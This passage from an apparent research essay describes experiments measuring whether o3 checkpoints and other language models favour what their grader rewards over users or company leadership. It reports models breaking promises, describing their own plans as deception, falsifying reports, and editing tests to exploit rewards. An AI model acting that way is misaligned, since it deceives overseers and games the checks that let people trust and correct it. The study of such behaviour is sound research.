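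1. The researchers choose two styles that exclude each other and don't affect whether a program works. They used three pairs: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and code that handles errors gracefully or stops at once.
2. They choose an authority to set against the grader. This is either the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, or a fictional European law that the model has little reason to care about.
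3. They generate about 4,600 documents for each authority. The documents describe what the authority prefers but not how AI models behave, so the model cannot simply copy an example.
4. They train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers style f and the other authority prefers its opposite. They train a second copy with the preferences swapped.
5. They give both copies the same coding tasks, without mentioning the preferences, and record how often each copy uses style f.

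Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be the rate of style f in the copy that learned that the grader G prefers f and the other authority D prefers its opposite. The *grader gap* is

R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f).

A model that writes comprehensions 70 per cent of the time regardless of the documents has a gap of 0. One that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows the other authority has a gap of −100. The researchers use the difference in log odds to average over styles, because a rate that starts at 95 per cent can rise by only 5 points however strong the effect is.

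To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to satisfy the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the authority it was trained to satisfy. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to satisfy users still slightly favoured the grader, but less than the original model had. The method therefore detected the effect of the training even where it ranked the wrong authority first.

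### What the checkpoints did

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from the same capabilities-focused run of o3. None had gone through safety training, unlike the o3 that OpenAI released, so the results don't show how the released model would behave. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination of styles and authorities, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

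Averaged over all the tasks, the gap between the grader and each of the three other authorities grew from the earliest to the latest checkpoint, with an estimated probability of 1.000 in each case. The gaps between pairs of other authorities changed much less. On short Python tasks, the grader's gap with every authority clearly grew, but on coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, the probability that the gap between the grader and users had grown was only 0.17.

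Another experiment gave the model a choice between honesty and finishing a task. The model needed a restricted tool to complete a coding assignment, but it could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other set, they had the opposite preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
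|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap in log odds is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. A second test, in which the model can avoid bad consequences by falsifying official reports, shows the same pattern.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any of these documents, so they did not make it dishonest. The other set changed its behaviour, making it keep its promise 91 per cent of the time. In that set, the leadership wanted the task completed, but the model gave it up anyway. This is evidence against the model having a simple goal of finishing tasks regardless of what the grader thinks.

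Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint much more honest. The researchers suspect that the documents drew attention to honesty and promises in general. Comparing the two sets removes much of this effect, because both discuss honesty, but a percentage from one set alone does not measure how the original checkpoint behaves.

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit their rewards. Redwood had rewarded the models whenever their code passed its tests, and both learned to edit the tests. When the models chose between comprehensions and loops on short Python tasks, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Redwood had separately judged that gpt-oss-120b had learned to exploit rewards more strongly than Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger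 gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than how to edit tests.

### Could the documents explain the gap?

The documents about the grader might be more vivid or believable than the others, even though the researchers matched the documents' number, total length and structure. They used the same documents for every checkpoint, so a constant bias would affect the size of the gap but could not explain why it grew, although a bias that became stronger during training could explain the growth.

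After long experience with graders, a model might more readily believe that a grader cares about quotation marks than that a chief executive does. To check this, the researchers asked the early and late checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents were. The late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings for every authority, with no clear advantage for the grader. The researchers consider this weak evidence, because a model's stated rating may not reflect how deeply it absorbs a document in training.

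Better memory could also explain the growing gap. All four checkpoints could recall the grader's preference almost perfectly when asked directly, but the late checkpoint brought up the documents more often while writing code. The gap still grew when the researchers compared answers with similar lengths of reasoning. It also grew, with a probability of at least 0.997, when they counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the documents correctly. That filter removed nearly all the early checkpoint's answers on most tasks, leaving few cases for the second comparison.

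Chance differences between training runs seem too small to explain the main results. The researchers trained a smaller model five times, on samples that shared more than 80 per cent of their documents, and the rate of comprehensions varied by only 4 points at the end. But fully independent runs would probably vary more, and these runs used an older version of the method.

They also searched about 80,000 answers for signs that a model suspected the documents were fake, and found one. A model could still have doubts it does not write down. They did not compare the models' answers to a wide range of unrelated prompts before and after fine-tuning, a comparison that might have revealed other changes.

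The disagreement with the prompt-based test is harder to dismiss. Højmark and colleagues expected reward-seeking to grow during training, and they treat the growth that fine-tuning shows as evidence that the method works. It would be circular to then use the same result to confirm their expectation. The models with known preferences give more independent support for fine-tuning. It is also plausible that the prompt-based test failed on the late checkpoint, which reasoned more about being tested and followed ordinary instructions less reliably.

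### Could the model be following an inferred instruction?

A model with an outcome goal might follow the grader because it takes the grader's preferences as evidence of what people want. The main control for this is an authority that disagrees with the grader. If users prefer loops, according to the documents, and the grader prefers comprehensions, a model that wants to please users has no reason to write comprehensions.

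This control works only if the model considers both preferences when it acts. When the o3 checkpoints wrote code, their reasoning sometimes mentioned the grader's preference but almost never anyone else's. They could usually recall the other preference when asked, so they had learned it, but it may not have influenced the code. A model that considers only the grader's preference about quotation marks could still treat it as a standard for good code. Restricting the analysis to answers that recall the documents correctly doesn't solve this, because an answer that recalls only the grader's preference passes the filter.

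The honesty experiment gives some evidence against this explanation. In one transcript, the late checkpoint wrote that the leadership regarded any broken promise as a failure and described its own plan as deception. It carried out the plan because it predicted that the grader would check whether the code worked. But the researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

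The follow-up post *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests a technique that would take less work and address the problem directly. Researchers could begin the model's reasoning with a sentence that recalls both preferences, which would make the conflict explicit, and then let the model continue. The technique would work less well for a model that does much of its reasoning without writing it down.

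A model might also recall both preferences and regard the grader as the higher authority. Some of the models trained to please the grader reasoned this way, treating OpenAI's grader as part of a chain of command that ranks above the user. Setting the grader against OpenAI's leadership makes this less likely, but the list of authorities is incomplete. For example, it omits OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

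### Does a grader gap show a signal goal?

If neither the documents nor an inferred instruction explained the gap, the late checkpoint's behaviour would depend on what it believes its grader rewards, which is how Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking. Their definition includes instrumental reward-seeking, so a schemer in the behavioral selection model could show the same gap as a model with a signal goal.

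The coding styles also fall short of Turner's test for a reward optimiser, which is whether a system prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A program works equally well with either kind of quotation mark, so a model can satisfy the grader without giving anything up. The promise experiment comes closer, since the late checkpoint usually left the task unfinished when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. But people also want promises to be kept, so the model was not choosing between reward and everything else of value.

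These experiments also fail the first condition for a clean test, that outcome and signal agree throughout training. The two clearly disagreed for Redwood Research's models, which earned reward for editing tests instead of solving problems. If the graders in o3's training also sometimes rewarded work that only looked correct, that training favoured attention to the grader, just as a reward based on the moisture sensor favours the damp cloth once the panel is off. The larger gap in the late checkpoint would then reflect what its rewards had favoured, not which goal training selects when both fit equally well.
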